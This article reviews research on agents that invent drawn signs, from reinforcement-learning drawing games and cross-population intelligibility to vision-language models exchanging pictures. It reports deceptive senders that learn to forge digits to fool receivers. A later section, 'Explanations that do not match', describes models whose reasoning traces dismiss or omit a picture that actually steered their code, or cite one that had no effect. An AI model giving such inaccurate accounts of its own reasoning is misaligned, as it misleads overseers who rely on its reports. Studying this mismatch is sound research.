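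The receiver uses the same network for drawings and real images, and in the basic version it can't tell them apart. The sender never sees a picture of the target. The program gives it only the correct action, and the sender chooses the parameters of a few curves, which the renderer draws on a canvas with some random noise. Each agent has one network for sending and another for acting on images. Both networks learn by reinforcement learning from the agent's own rewards, so no gradient passes between agents.

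Any likeness in the drawings therefore has to come from the receivers' vision. A sender can discover that a certain shape makes others act as if they had seen a snake, and the reward then reinforces drawing that shape. Spiegel and colleagues take this idea from animal signalling. An animal that has learned to flee when it hears a certain screech will also flee when a rival imitates the screech to get the food for itself. The imitation works without any agreement between the two animals because the real screech already makes the listener flee.

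### Forgeries and abstract marks

The first experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Five agents played, and each drawing consisted of two curves, enough for a passable digit. Populations of up to 20 agents gave similar results.

In the deceptive version, the sender gained when a receiver acted on its drawing, and the receiver lost. As receivers became harder to fool, senders improved until their drawings were convincing copies of handwritten digits. In the cooperative version, both gained when the receiver chose the right action. The first drawings looked vaguely like digits but soon turned into abstract marks, which the receivers still understood. The same happened when agents switched to cooperation after 300 epochs (blocks of training) of deception, although they were drawing good digits when they switched.

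The researchers' setup favoured this drift because it made communication more rewarding than acting on real images and reduced the share of agents that dealt with real images. Receivers then saw mostly drawings, so a drawing had to resemble earlier drawings more than it had to resemble a digit. *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents* (2026) reports a similar outcome for agents that used sketches to convey how many dots they saw. The size of a sketch partly reflected how widely the dots were spread, but the signs were mostly arbitrary.

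To track the change, Spiegel and colleagues trained a separate network, the iconicity probe, to recognise real digits. The probe gives each drawing a probability for every digit, and the researchers calculated the entropy of these probabilities, which is 0 when one digit has all the probability and highest when all ten digits are equally likely. The entropy was low soon after the agents began to communicate and then rose sharply, which fits a move from pictures to symbols.

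Low entropy measures the probe's confidence but not its accuracy. A drawing meant as a 3 would still count as iconic if the probe confidently classified it as an 8. The probe was also trained on the same digit dataset as the agents, and no people judged the drawings.

### The signification gap

A sender can forge digits because a few curves are enough to draw something that a receiver takes for the real thing. Spiegel and colleagues next used small photographs from ten CIFAR-100 classes, converted to grey: bicycle, butterfly, camel, crab, dolphin, palm tree, rocket, snail, snake and spider. A sender with three curves can't draw a palm tree that such a receiver would mistake for a photograph of one.

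The researchers call this obstacle a signification gap. All the drawings a sender can make form one region in the space of possible images, and the images a receiver treats as a given object form another. The two regions overlap for digits but not for palm trees, and the distance between them is the gap. Its size depends on the object, the drawing tools and the receiver's vision.

Agents can still learn to communicate from reward alone, but slowly. The receiver has to find the right action by chance for a mark that resembles nothing in particular, much as the players in Barrett's urn model did for a signal. The resulting signs are arbitrary from the start. When people see a stick figure of a horse, they seem instead to recognize it as a drawing and ask what it could be meant to show.

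### Borrowing from a theory of conversation

The Rational Speech Acts model, which Goodman and Frank (2016) review in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, describes this kind of reasoning for words. According to *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026), it is a dominant approach in computational work on how people use language in context.

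Suppose there are three faces, one with a hat and glasses, one with glasses only, and one with neither. A speaker can say only "my friend has a hat" or "my friend has glasses". Most people who hear "glasses" pick the face with glasses only. The model reaches this answer in three steps:

1. An imaginary literal listener knows only what the words mean. After "hat" this listener is certain of the first face, and after "glasses" it gives 50% to each face with glasses.
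2. A speaker prefers the words that would make the literal listener more certain of the right face. In the simplest setting the speaker chooses in proportion to that certainty, so for the face with both items the speaker says "hat" with probability 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%, and "glasses" 33% of the time. For the face with glasses only, the speaker always says "glasses".
3. The real listener reasons backwards with Bayes' rule, which weighs each explanation by how likely it made the evidence. After "glasses", the two faces have weights of 100 and 33, so the listener gives 75% to the face with glasses only.

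Goodman and Frank report that even three-year-olds show signs of this inference when they can see all the objects. But the inference starts with a literal listener who already knows what "hat" means. Before anyone has agreed on what any drawing stands for, a literal listener has no known meanings to start from.

### Using vision as the dictionary

Spiegel and colleagues put the receiver's vision in the dictionary's place. They call the result visual theory of mind, meaning the ability to reason about what others can draw and how they see. Let f_i(s) be the strength with which drawing s triggers the response to object i. The sender's preference for a drawing is

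P_send(s | i) ∝ f_i(s) / Σ_(j≠i) f_j(s)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The preferred drawing triggers the response to the target strongly and the other responses weakly. The receiver then applies Bayes' rule with one extra factor:

P_recv(i | s) ∝ P_send(s | i) × P(i) × P_ref(i)

P(i) is how common object i is. The referent sensitivity P_ref(i) is 1 divided by the average of f_i over all the drawings a sender might make. It is large for objects that drawings rarely evoke, so the receiver needs less evidence to conclude that a drawing shows one of them.

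Take two equally common objects, a palm tree and a spider, and a sender that can make only two drawings. The response strengths here are invented for illustration:

| | Upright line with a tuft | Blob with legs |
|---|---|---|
| Tree response | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Spider response | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Sender's score for tree | 0.08/0.16 = 0.5 | 0.02/0.84 = 0.024 |
| Sender's score for spider | 0.16/0.08 = 2 | 0.84/0.02 = 42 |
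| Receiver's probability of tree, without P_ref | 20% | under 1% |
| Receiver's probability of tree, with P_ref | 71% | under 1% |

A receiver that picked the object with the highest response would answer "spider" both times and be right half the time. The sender draws the tufted line for the tree, because its tree response is 0.5 and the blob's is only 0.024, and draws the blob for the spider. The average response is 0.05 for the tree and 0.50 for the spider, so P_ref is 20 for the tree and 2 for the spider. For the tufted line, the receiver compares 0.5 × 20 = 10 with 2 × 2 = 4 and picks the tree. The line still looks more like a spider than a tree, but far less like a spider than a drawing of a spider would.

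Strictly, the receiver should also turn the sender's scores for each object into probabilities by dividing them by their total over all possible drawings. In this example, that step alone would give the right answer for both drawings with 95% confidence, so its effect overlaps with that of P_ref. In the simulations, however, agents communicated less well without P_ref.

The formula has a weakness because the sender's score depends only on a ratio. A scribble that looks like neither a tree nor a spider might have a tree response of 0.002 and a spider response of 0.001. It would score 2 for the tree, four times as much as the tufted line. Such a drawing would work only if both agents agreed on very faint responses.

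### Consulting one's own eyes

An agent can't look inside its partner to find f_i, and it can't try every possible drawing. In what Spiegel and colleagues call mirror cognition, each agent uses its own vision and drawings as a stand-in for its partner's. At the start of training, the sender makes ten drawings, scores them with its own network and sends the best, but by epoch 750 it makes only one.

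Choi, Lazaridou and de Freitas (2018) used an older form of this idea in *Compositional Obverter Communication Learning From Raw Visual Input*. Their speaker builds a message by repeatedly adding the symbol that makes the speaker itself most certain that the message fits its image. The agents took turns speaking and listening, and eventually they used nearly the same few names for each of 40 coloured shapes. They could not understand each other at first, because an untrained network cannot yet judge its own messages usefully. At round 40 each agent still sent the same message for every object, and the agents passed 90% accuracy only after about 7,000 rounds. The drawers in CURVES have the same problem at the start, since they also adjust their drawings to raise their own score. Agents in the Signification Game can judge their own drawings from the first one onwards because they already recognise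 real trees and spiders.

### Ten kinds of photograph

In the second set of experiments, ten agents played with the ten CIFAR-100 classes and drawings of three curves. Half of the images receivers saw were photographs and half were drawings. The agents could now tell the two apart and used the inference only for drawings.

Agents with the inference could convey about half of the ten objects almost immediately, compared with one in ten by guessing. After about 300 epochs, they communicated well. Agents that learned from reward alone struggled for hundreds of epochs, and their signs were hard to recognise in the iconicity probe. For one agent whose estimates the researchers examined, P_ref was largest for the palm tree and smallest for the spider, because the agent could see a spider in almost any early scribble.

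Over time, the P_ref values of the objects converged. When they are all equal, the factor drops out and leaves Bayes' rule. In *A Grounded and Naturalistic Approach to Language Invention* (2025), a short summary of the work, Spiegel points out that the model then becomes the Rational Speech Acts model, although nobody gave the agents a dictionary. The signs also became more abstract. *Visual Theory of Mind Enables the Invention of Proto-Writing* (2025), the conference version of the paper, places six stages of one palm-tree sign, from epoch 150 to epoch 1,720, beside the history of the Chinese character for "tree". The resemblance is suggestive, but it rests on a single pair that the researchers chose.

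The source of the inferring agents' advantage is less clear. Their sender could choose the best of ten drawings, and their receiver applied Bayes' rule and corrected for difficulty. The researchers report removing only the difficulty correction. Choosing the best drawing might have produced part of the advantage even with a receiver that made no inferences.

### How people adjust their drawings

If people reason in this way, they should draw differently depending on what else the receiver might pick. Fan, Hawkins and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Pragmatic Inference and Visual Abstraction Enable Contextual Flexibility During Visual Communication*. They paired 192 people online and showed both members of each pair the same four objects in different positions. In "close" games the objects were all of one kind, such as four dogs, and in "far" games they were a bird, a car, a chair and a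 dog. Each object was the target only once, so pairs had no chance to shorten an earlier drawing of it. The researchers then asked 112 new people to match the drawings to all 32 objects in the experiment:

| | Far | Close |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent drawing | 13.7 seconds | 30.3 seconds |
| Partner picks the target (chance 25%) | 99.7% | 87.9% |
| New person picks the target (chance 3%) | 37.5% | 54.2% |

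When the drawing only had to show that the object was a dog, people spent less than half as long on it, and their partners almost never chose the wrong object. Outsiders found these quick drawings harder to identify, but the drawings still showed more than the kind of object. Eight of the 32 objects were dogs, so someone who recognised only "dog" and then guessed would have been right 12.5% of the time.

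Fan and colleagues explained the results with an extension of the Rational Speech Acts model to drawings. Their model sketcher weighs the resemblance between the drawing and the target, the probability that an imagined viewer would pick the target from the four objects, and the time the drawing takes. The imagined viewer chooses with a softmax over the resemblances, multiplied by a constant α. With α = 10 and made-up resemblances, a quick and a detailed sketch of a dog compare like this:

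| Sketch | Resemblance to target | Resemblance to each distractor, far / close | Viewer is right, far | Viewer is right, close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.5 | 0 / 0.4 | 98% | 48% |
| Detailed | 0.7 | 0 / 0.3 | 99.7% | 95% |

The extra detail adds less than two percentage points when the other objects are a bird, a car and a chair, but 47 points when they are other dogs, so only the second case justifies the time. This model also rewards resemblance for its own sake, which the score in the Signification Game does not, so it would not favour the faint scribble that looks like neither a tree nor a spider.

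The full model chose the version of a drawing that suited the situation in about 57% to 62% of cases, where chance is 50%. It did no better than chance when the researchers removed either the distractors or the effort of drawing from the model. This supports the idea that people take both into account, although the effect is modest. The model can't draw and only chooses among types of sketch that people had already made.

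The model's vision mattered more than its reasoning. The researchers estimated resemblance with VGG and had the model rank 64 types of sketch, one for each object in each kind of game. It ranked the right type about third with VGG's late layers and about 23rd with its early ones.

Fan and colleagues also cite studies in which infants, people from regions without a tradition of pictures, and other primates recognised line drawings of familiar things without any experience of drawings. This complicates the proposal by Spiegel and colleagues that humans alone invented writing because they could reason about a partner's drawings. Vision as good as ours may be enough to recognise many line drawings. If so, the gap in the simulation may owe much to the agents' weak vision, since they learned from only 5,000 small grey photographs. However, Spiegel and colleagues cite evidence that great apes understand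 pictographs less well than people, so the comparison with animals is unsettled.

### When partners see differently

Mirror cognition works only if the partner sees much as the sender does. In the tree and spider example, suppose the receiver's responses to the tufted line are 0.05 for tree and 0.25 for spider, instead of 0.08 and 0.16, with everything else the same. The probability it assigns to the tree falls from 71% to 38%, so it picks the spider. The sender can't anticipate this because it uses only its own vision.

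The Signification Game makes this unlikely because its agents all have the same kind of vision network and learn from the same photographs. In the second experiments they also continue to see photographs half of the time, which keeps their vision tied to real objects. In the two-photo game, Bouchacourt and Baroni found that agents without such a tie came to see images much as their partners did, but no longer captured what the images showed. In a mathematical model in *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication* (2025), starting to communicate without feedback depends partly on how well the agents' mental representations align.

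Partners can learn to communicate without perceiving alike. Pitzer and Mihai (2026), in *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities*, trained a sender that heard a sound, such as a dog barking, with a receiver that saw images. The messages were strings of ones and zeros. They then gave the sender a new receiver that heard sounds, as it did itself, and continued training:

| Extra training with the new receiver | Success with new receiver | Success with original receiver |
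|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 epochs | 53.3% | 82.0% |
| 15 epochs | 75.4% | 77.7% |
| 100 epochs | 84.2% | 71.2% |

The original pair did well although one agent heard and the other saw, because they had trained together. Both agents in the new pair heard, but they started at the level of random guessing because a string of bits doesn't sound like the dog it refers to. Mirror cognition therefore needs partners that see alike and messages that they can judge with that same vision. A drawing, unlike an arbitrary symbol, can meet the second condition.

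A sender could also learn how a particular partner sees. In *Modeling Conceptual Understanding in Image Reference Games*, Corona, Alaniz and Akata (2019) built a sender that describes one of two photographs by naming an attribute, such as "black wing". Each receiver understands some attributes and mostly guesses at the others, and the sender remembers which attributes worked. Within the first 20 games, it identified what a new receiver didn't understand, at least five times faster than a sender that tried attributes at random. But the attributes already had agreed meanings and the sender was told after every game whether it had succeeded, so this method can repair a mismatch only after communication has begun.

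An agent that draws has the least reason to assume its partner sees as it does when that partner is a person. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) compares the mistakes of people and vision networks on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, networks that relied mostly on texture scored about 0.07, and a network that followed shape in 81% of its decisions scored 0.195. A network that relies on shape is therefore better at judging whether a person would understand its drawings, but still poor at it.

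## Drawing for partners from another group

Two networks that process images similarly can still fail to interpret each other's messages if they trained with different partners. Agents that train together often co-adapt, meaning they come to rely on habits that no other partner shares. To test for co-adaptation, researchers pair a sender with a receiver it never trained with and compare the pair's success rate with the rate each agent achieves with its usual partners. The test is zero-shot if the new pair gets no practice together first.

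How well an agent communicates with a new partner depends on where the partner comes from. Two agents from the same group that have never met may still have trained with the same third agent, or be connected through a longer chain of partners. Agents from separate groups have no such connection, so they can understand each other only if both groups arrived at similar messages independently.

### Why separately chosen codes rarely match

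With N meanings and N signals, Lewis's game has N! equally good codes. Two pairs of agents might each settle on one of these codes at random, after which a sender from one pair plays with a receiver from the other. The sender's signal for any meaning is equally likely to be any of the N signals in the receiver's code, and only one of those leads the receiver to the right meaning, so the receiver is right with probability 1/N. On average the two agents agree on N × 1/N = 1 meaning out of N, which is no better than if the receiver ignored the signal and guessed.

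With three meanings, the receiver's code can be any of six:

| Receiver's code compared with the sender's | Number of codes | Meanings understood |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 | 3 |
| One signal matches, the other two are swapped | 3 | 1 |
| No signal matches | 2 | 0 |

The six codes give 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 understood meanings, an average of one per code, which is a success rate of 33%.

The argument also holds for neural networks. The initial weights for symbol 17 and symbol 90 are drawn from the same random distribution, so for every possible training run there is an equally likely one in which the two symbols have swapped roles. This is true however many agents train together, so agents from two separate populations should understand each other's arbitrary symbols no better than agents from two separate pairs.

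Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, trained six agents separately in a game with three things to name and five symbols. Each agent practised by playing both roles itself and reached perfect success. When paired with each other, the agents succeeded 39% of the time on average (chance 33%). Success varied widely (standard deviation 32 points), as one would expect if some pairs happened to share most of a code and others shared none of it.

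The one-in-N result assumes that all codes are equally likely. If training gives a meaning the signal s with probability q(s), two separate runs choose the same signal for that meaning with probability Σ q(s)². With ten equally likely signals, this is 10 × 0.1² = 10%. If one signal comes up half of the time and the other nine share the rest equally, the probability rises to 28%. If that signal comes up 90% of the time, it rises to 81%. Training might favour some drawings in this way, since a vertical line is an easier sign for the digit 1 than a pair of loops.

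Agents can also have a reason to prefer certain symbols if the game makes some codes better than others. In *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021), some messages are penalised more than others and some meanings come up more often. Agents do best by using the least penalised message for the most common meaning, which gives separately trained agents a reason to choose the same code. The earlier *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020) combined the same two pressures and found that agents still did substantially worse with strangers than with training partners.

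Strangers can also agree on a code during the game. In Cope and Schoots's game, the teacher first names each of the three things while the student can see it, and only then sends the message that counts. The six agents did not use these names because they could rely on a memorised code. Cope and Schoots then shuffled the symbols in every training game, which made a memorised code useless, and success between strangers rose to 96%. This method needs a naming phase before communication can start, which a drawing that people or networks can recognise would not need.

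### What larger populations did for symbols

In laboratory experiments, larger groups of people develop more regular languages, so researchers expected larger populations of networks to develop better codes. Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication at Scale*, tested this with 1,024 candidates (chance 0.1%) and messages of ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20. These are the success rates on new images:

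| Population | Celebrity faces | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, average of ten runs | 89.0% | 96.1% |
| One pair, best of ten runs | 90.7% | 97.6% |
| 10 pairs | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| 50 pairs | 90.7% | 95.3% |
| 50 pairs with imitation | 92.8% | 96.7% |

The fairest comparison for a population is the best single pair, because training ten separate pairs and keeping the best takes about as much computation as training a population of ten. By that standard, a larger population brought no consistent benefit. Imitation, in which senders regularly copy the most successful sender in a random sample, helped a little.

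Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*. In the usual training, a receiver that plays with several senders can learn all their codes, so the senders have no reason to agree as long as no two use the same message for different things. Michel and colleagues show mathematically that, once such a population has settled, its senders maximise the same quantity as a single sender would, however many there are.

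To test for co-adaptation, they arranged 20 agents in a ring and trained each one only with its two neighbours and itself. They also tried a different kind of training, in which each receiver learns only from the sender belonging to the same agent. A sender still earns rewards from its neighbours' receivers, but those receivers no longer adapt to it, so the sender has to adapt to them. The objects were either ImageNet photographs or lists of four attributes with ten values each:

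| Training | Photographs, training partners | Photographs, new partners | Lists, training partners | Lists, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 97.1% | 5.4% | 99.9% | 7.8% |
| Receiver learns only from its own sender | 99.8% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 40.4% |

With the usual training, success on photographs fell almost to zero for agents only two places apart. Training with more partners also solved much of the problem. On the attribute lists, the usual method reached 79.7% success with new partners when each agent trained with four neighbours instead of two, and 98.1% with six.

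Differences in learning speed between agents can also help. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (Rita, Strub and colleagues, 2022) first tested agents that all learned at the same speed. Population size correlated negatively with four measures of code quality, with correlations from −0.14 to −0.52. When each agent had its own learning speed, the senders' messages became more alike as the population grew from 2 to 20 senders and receivers (correlation 0.55), and the codes became 22% more compositional on average. The best populations of two senders and two receivers, in which the senders learned faster than the receivers, still had better codes than the larger mixed populations.

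Agents that alternate between sending and receiving agree most closely. Toquebiau and colleagues tested populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 such agents on everyday scenes with two candidates (chance 50%). After 100,000 games per agent, the success rates were 99.0%, 97.4% and 95.9%, and two agents used the same symbol for the same scene 91% to 92% of the time at every size. As the researchers gave more weight to imitation, the agents agreed more and newcomers learned the code faster, in under 5,000 games instead of about 10,000.

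All these studies measured success or agreement within one connected population. A thousand agents can share one language, but nothing would lead a second thousand, trained separately, to develop the same one.

### Sixteen groups that draw

Kim tests exactly this case, with drawings instead of symbols. The measure is called zero-shot mutual intelligibility, after the linguists' term for how well speakers of related languages understand each other. For M groups of n agents, it is

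ZMI = (1 / (M(M − 1)n²)) Σ P(a → b)

where P(a → b) is the probability that receiver b picks the target that sender a has drawn. The sum runs over every sender and every receiver from a different group. Direction matters, because one group may read another's drawings better than the reverse.

Kim trained 16 groups for each group size, which gives 16 × 15 = 240 ordered pairs of groups. With 256 agents per group, there are almost 16 million combinations of sender and receiver, so Kim sampled combinations at random until the estimate was accurate to within 1%.

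Within a group, any sender could play with any receiver. The sender drew 20 straight lines, and the receiver chose among ten candidate images, one from each class in the collection. As in Mihai and Hare's class game with different photographs, the receiver saw a different image of the target's class from the one the sender saw. The sender therefore had only ten possible meanings to convey, and two groups with arbitrary private codes should understand each other 10% of the time.

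Kim trained groups of different sizes until the members of each understood each other equally well, at 95% for MNIST's handwritten digits and 60% for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. A fixed number of updates per network would have given agents in large groups too little practice with each partner, while a fixed amount of practice per pair would have given each network in a large group far more training than one in a small group.

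| Images | Agents per group | Own group | Other groups, mean | Other groups, median | Share of the possible gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 | 95% | 22.9% | | 15% |
| Digits | 256 | 95% | 89.8% | 97.4% | 94% |
| Photographs | 1 | 60% | 15.7% | | 11% |
| Photographs | 64 | 60% | 46.0% | 48.9% | 72% |

The last column divides the gain over chance with other groups by the gain with the agent's own group. Even agents that trained alone did better than chance with strangers, so their drawings were not completely arbitrary. In the largest groups, the median success rate for digits was above the level at which training stopped, so most of these groups understood each other about as well as their own members. The lower mean shows that some pairs of groups did much worse.

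The same pattern appeared when Kim stopped training earlier or later, allowed 10 or 30 lines, or used five candidates. It also appeared with celebrities' faces, where the sender and receiver saw the same picture. Making the networks more than four times larger, while keeping one agent per group, did not help consistently, so network size alone does not explain the effect of having more partners.

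A likely reason is that with 256 receivers, changes that suit only one have little effect on the average, so the sender mainly keeps the features that work for most.

This requires variety among both senders and receivers. Kim also trained groups in which many senders shared one receiver or many receivers shared one sender, and success with strangers rose much more slowly. Many senders can all adapt to one receiver's habits, and many receivers can all learn one sender's habits, as they did in the populations that Michel and colleagues analysed.

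### The cost of more partners

The number of training steps a group needed grew roughly in proportion to its size, although the number of possible sender-receiver pairs grew with the square. A group of 256 agents has 65,536 such pairs but needed about 256 times as many steps as one agent, so the training per agent stayed roughly constant. Kim concludes that agents do not memorise each partner's quirks, since that would take more training per agent as the group grew.

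The proportional growth is only moderate evidence for this. A statistical test found no sign of a curve, but that does not prove the relationship is linear. Kim's stopping rule also averages success over a period that grows in proportion to the group, which may account for part of the pattern. The success with receivers from other groups is better evidence, because memorised quirks would not help with them.

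Kim also measured how much drawings of the same image differed between senders. As groups grew, differences between groups shrank and differences within each group increased. In the largest groups, members differed from each other almost as much as from outsiders, so a large group does not settle on one standard drawing for each digit. In Toquebiau's populations, by contrast, two members agreed on a symbol equally often whether there were 10 agents or 1,000. A receiver can recognize a slightly different drawing of a 7, but it cannot understand a different symbol until it has learned it.

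### Whether the drawings look more like their targets

Kim's explanation is that agents in large groups can't rely on private signs, so they draw more of what the target looks like. To test this, Kim set a standard for a good likeness in 20 lines by training a separate sender with only a perceptual loss, with no receiver or game. Kim then measured how far the agents' drawings were from this sender's sketches, both in pixels and in an autoencoder's compressed representation of each drawing.

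Drawings from larger groups were closer to the reference sketches by both measures and with both sets of images. Agents whose drawings were closer also did better with strangers. The correlations between distance and success ranged from −0.50 to −0.74, so distance statistically accounts for 25% to 55% of the variation in success.

These correlations combine agents from groups of all sizes, and group size could affect likeness and success separately. Suppose every agent that trained alone had a distance of 10 and succeeded 16% of the time, while every agent from a group of 64 had a distance of 5 and succeeded 46% of the time. The correlation would be −1, although distance would predict nothing about agents from groups of the same size. The correlation within each group size would be more useful. Kim reports very small p-values, but they overstate the evidence because agents from the same group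 trained together and are not independent.

The reference sketches also come from the same kind of sender network as the agents' drawings. If such networks tend to place lines in certain parts of the canvas, a drawing could move closer to the reference without looking any more like a digit or a photograph. Even the largest groups' drawings remain highly abstract, so "closer to a likeness" is only a relative description.

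Changing the likeness directly would be a stronger test. Kim could have rewarded lone agents for likeness, as Mihai and Hare did, and checked whether strangers then understood their drawings. Kim could also have pushed the drawings of large groups towards an unrelated picture, like the dog in Mihai and Hare's experiment. If strangers still understood those drawings, likeness could not be the main cause.

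### What the strangers had in common

Kim did not run the same experiment with symbols, and earlier studies of populations that used symbols tested them only on partners from the same population. However, the one-in-N argument makes the result fairly predictable. Separate groups using arbitrary symbols should stay at about 10% at any size, so the rise to 89.8% shows that something about this channel favours some signs over others.

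The experiment can't show whether that something is likeness. A more informative control would send the receiver the same amount of information without a picture, as a plain list of the 80 numbers that describe the lines. If large groups still understood each other, the drawings' appearance couldn't be the explanation.

The groups differed only in their random starting values and the games they happened to play, because all the agents had the same network design and learned from the same images in the same way. Features that work for most receivers in one group may work in another because networks of this design respond to the same lines. Agents with a different design might not understand the drawings.

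Agents with different designs can communicate well when they train together. In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023) trained seven agents with different pretrained vision networks to communicate using messages of 16 continuous numbers. Across all 49 combinations of sender and receiver, the agents picked the right photograph out of 64 an average of 96.8% of the time (chance is 1.6%). A new network also learned the community's code faster than an enlarged community could develop one from scratch. But the original agents had trained together, and the newcomer had to learn their code first. Kim's test would need separate groups with different designs that had never practised together.

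The images may have helped too. MNIST's digits are already pen strokes, so 20 lines can nearly copy one, and a receiver that recognises digits has less to learn about drawings of them. Success with strangers was much lower on CIFAR-10's photographs, but the groups were also smaller, so the two results are not directly comparable. In both datasets, drawings only have to distinguish ten classes. With hundreds of classes, or several similar animals among the candidates, strangers would need to share much finer distinctions.

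Kim's senders also had no reason to simplify a likeness into a mark that only their group understood, because they always drew 20 lines and gained nothing by drawing fewer. In the human chains that Caldwell and Smith studied, drawings became simpler as newcomers gradually replaced the most experienced members, and experienced members of different chains could no longer understand each other's signs. Kim did not test whether large groups would still understand each other under a reward for short drawings like the one Qiu and colleagues used.

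## Drawing games between pretrained vision-language models

Kim's agents started with random parameters, so every link between a drawing and its meaning had to form during the game. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and writes text, has already trained on billions of photographs, diagrams, icons and artworks. Before the first round, it can usually name a drawn spiral and connect it with related ideas.

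In most drawing games between pretrained vision-language models, the models' parameters stay fixed. The sender reads its instructions, sends a message and sees how the receiver responded, but it retains what it learns only until the conversation ends. Because no gradient passes between the agents, the renderer doesn't have to be differentiable, and the sender can draw by writing an ordinary computer program.

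Pretraining also breaks the symmetry of Lewis's game, in which signals are arbitrary and agents that have never played together do no better than chance. Models that have seen many stop signs are more likely to use red for "stop" than for "go". Pretrained agents may therefore understand each other without practice. People may still not understand them, because models can also learn associations that people don't have.

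### What a red heart does

Tartaglini and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Stanford, first tested how simple pictures affect a model doing another task. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to write a program that lists the items in a binary tree, a structure in which every item branches into at most two others. Either a recursive program, which calls itself on each branch, or an iterative program, which uses a loop, can do this.

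The prompt began with a picture of one coloured shape and told the model to choose a strategy "looking at the provided image". The researchers collected 20 programs for each picture and compared how often they were recursive with how often they were without a picture. Without a picture, Claude and GPT-5.4 always wrote iterative programs, and Gemini wrote recursive ones 40% of the time. With a red heart, Claude and GPT-5.4 always wrote recursive programs. With a yellow tick, Gemini wrote recursive programs 90% of the time.

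The full set had 288 symbols, with 24 shapes in 12 colours each. Averaged over all colours, triangles raised Claude's share of recursive programs by 83 points and hearts by 79. Hearts had the largest effect on GPT-5.4, raising its share by 54 points. A branching arrow, which looks more like recursion to a programmer, raised GPT-5.4's share by only 21 points and did not raise Claude's.

The effect depended on the picture itself. The researchers found little or no effect from random noise, photographs of animals, or the words "an image of a pink heart" repeated until they took up as much of the prompt as the picture. Rotating a shape or scrambling its pixels usually weakened its influence. The effect also nearly disappeared in Claude and GPT-5.4 when the researchers removed the instruction to choose and asked for "either" strategy.

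Similar effects appeared outside this problem. Hearts and pink shapes moved all three models towards poetic prose, and round shapes moved Claude and Gemini towards a way of storing data in a ring. But the models shared few associations. When the researchers compared six models, including three older or smaller ones, across all 288 symbols, the correlation between the two models' responses was no stronger than 0.16 in 13 of the 15 pairs.

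### Explanations that do not match

Tartaglini and colleagues also showed each model the symbols and asked directly whether they suggested recursion or iteration. The answers correlated only weakly with the symbols' effects on the programs, at 0.22 for Claude, 0.29 for Gemini and 0.31 for GPT-5.4. Claude called one plain triangle "iterative", explaining that it contained no smaller triangles, but the same triangle made Claude write recursive programs every time.

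The researchers then examined reasoning traces, the text a model generates before its answer. Claude returned no traces. The researchers counted a symbol as having an effect if it changed the share of recursive programs by at least ten percentage points. For symbols that had an effect, 71.5% of Gemini's traces described the picture as irrelevant, usually giving technical reasons for the choice instead.

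This figure probably overstates the mismatch. Gemini already wrote recursive programs 40% of the time, so with 20 samples, a symbol with no effect would cross the ten-point threshold about half the time by chance. The sorting program also counted a trace as dismissive if it mentioned the shape without judging its relevance.

GPT-5.4 mostly made the opposite error. When a symbol had no measurable effect, GPT-5.4 still cited it as a reason for the choice in 74.7% of traces. Some of these explanations may have been accurate. GPT-5.4 always wrote iterative programs even without a picture, so following a symbol that suggested iteration would not have produced a measurable change.

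In a cleaner test, the prompt included the picture but no text about it. Some symbols still raised the share of recursive programs by up to 100 percentage points for Claude, 60 for Gemini and 50 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 never mentioned the picture in its traces.

### One symbol or a whole drawing

Next, Tartaglini and colleagues had the models send pictures to each other. The sender and receiver were always copies of the same model, and they played three games:

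- **Coding strategy:** The sender had to get the receiver to use a particular strategy, such as recursion, and had up to 20 attempts.
- **Concepts:** The receiver had to pick the right concept from four, such as art, science, history and philosophy. The sender had up to five attempts.
- **Stories:** The receiver had to pick the right three-sentence story from four, again within five attempts. In one story, a knight pulls a thorn from a dragon's paw.

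The sender communicated through either symbols or free drawing. With symbols, it picked from the set of 288 and could rotate, resize or stretch its choice. It could combine up to five symbols for a story. With free drawing, it wrote code that drew on a white canvas of 400 by 400 pixels. Letters and numbers were not allowed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked for them.

After each attempt the receiver answered ten times independently, and the sender saw the results. An attempt succeeded only if all ten answers were right, which would happen about once in a million attempts if the receiver guessed among four options. These are the results for concepts and stories:

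| Game | Model | Drawing: first attempt worked | Drawing: never worked | Symbols: first attempt worked | Symbols: never worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.0% | 0.0% | 60.3% | 28.2% |
| Concepts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 1.4% | 35.7% | 47.1% |
| Concepts | GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 6.4% | 51.4% | 30.4% |
| Stories | Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 33.5% | 35.3% |
| Stories | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.7% | 0.0% | 63.3% | 8.3% |
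| Stories | GPT-5.4 | 98.0% | 0.0% | 37.6% | 29.9% |

Across both games, free drawings worked on the first attempt in 91.2% of runs and eventually in 97.8%. Symbols worked on the first attempt in 47.8% of runs and never worked in 30.7%.

These figures measure something different from the success rates in the earlier games. If each symbol message had had a 93% chance of being understood, about 48% of first attempts would have produced ten right answers in a row, and only about 4% of runs would have failed five times in a row. Far more runs failed, so symbols must have conveyed some targets well and others very badly.

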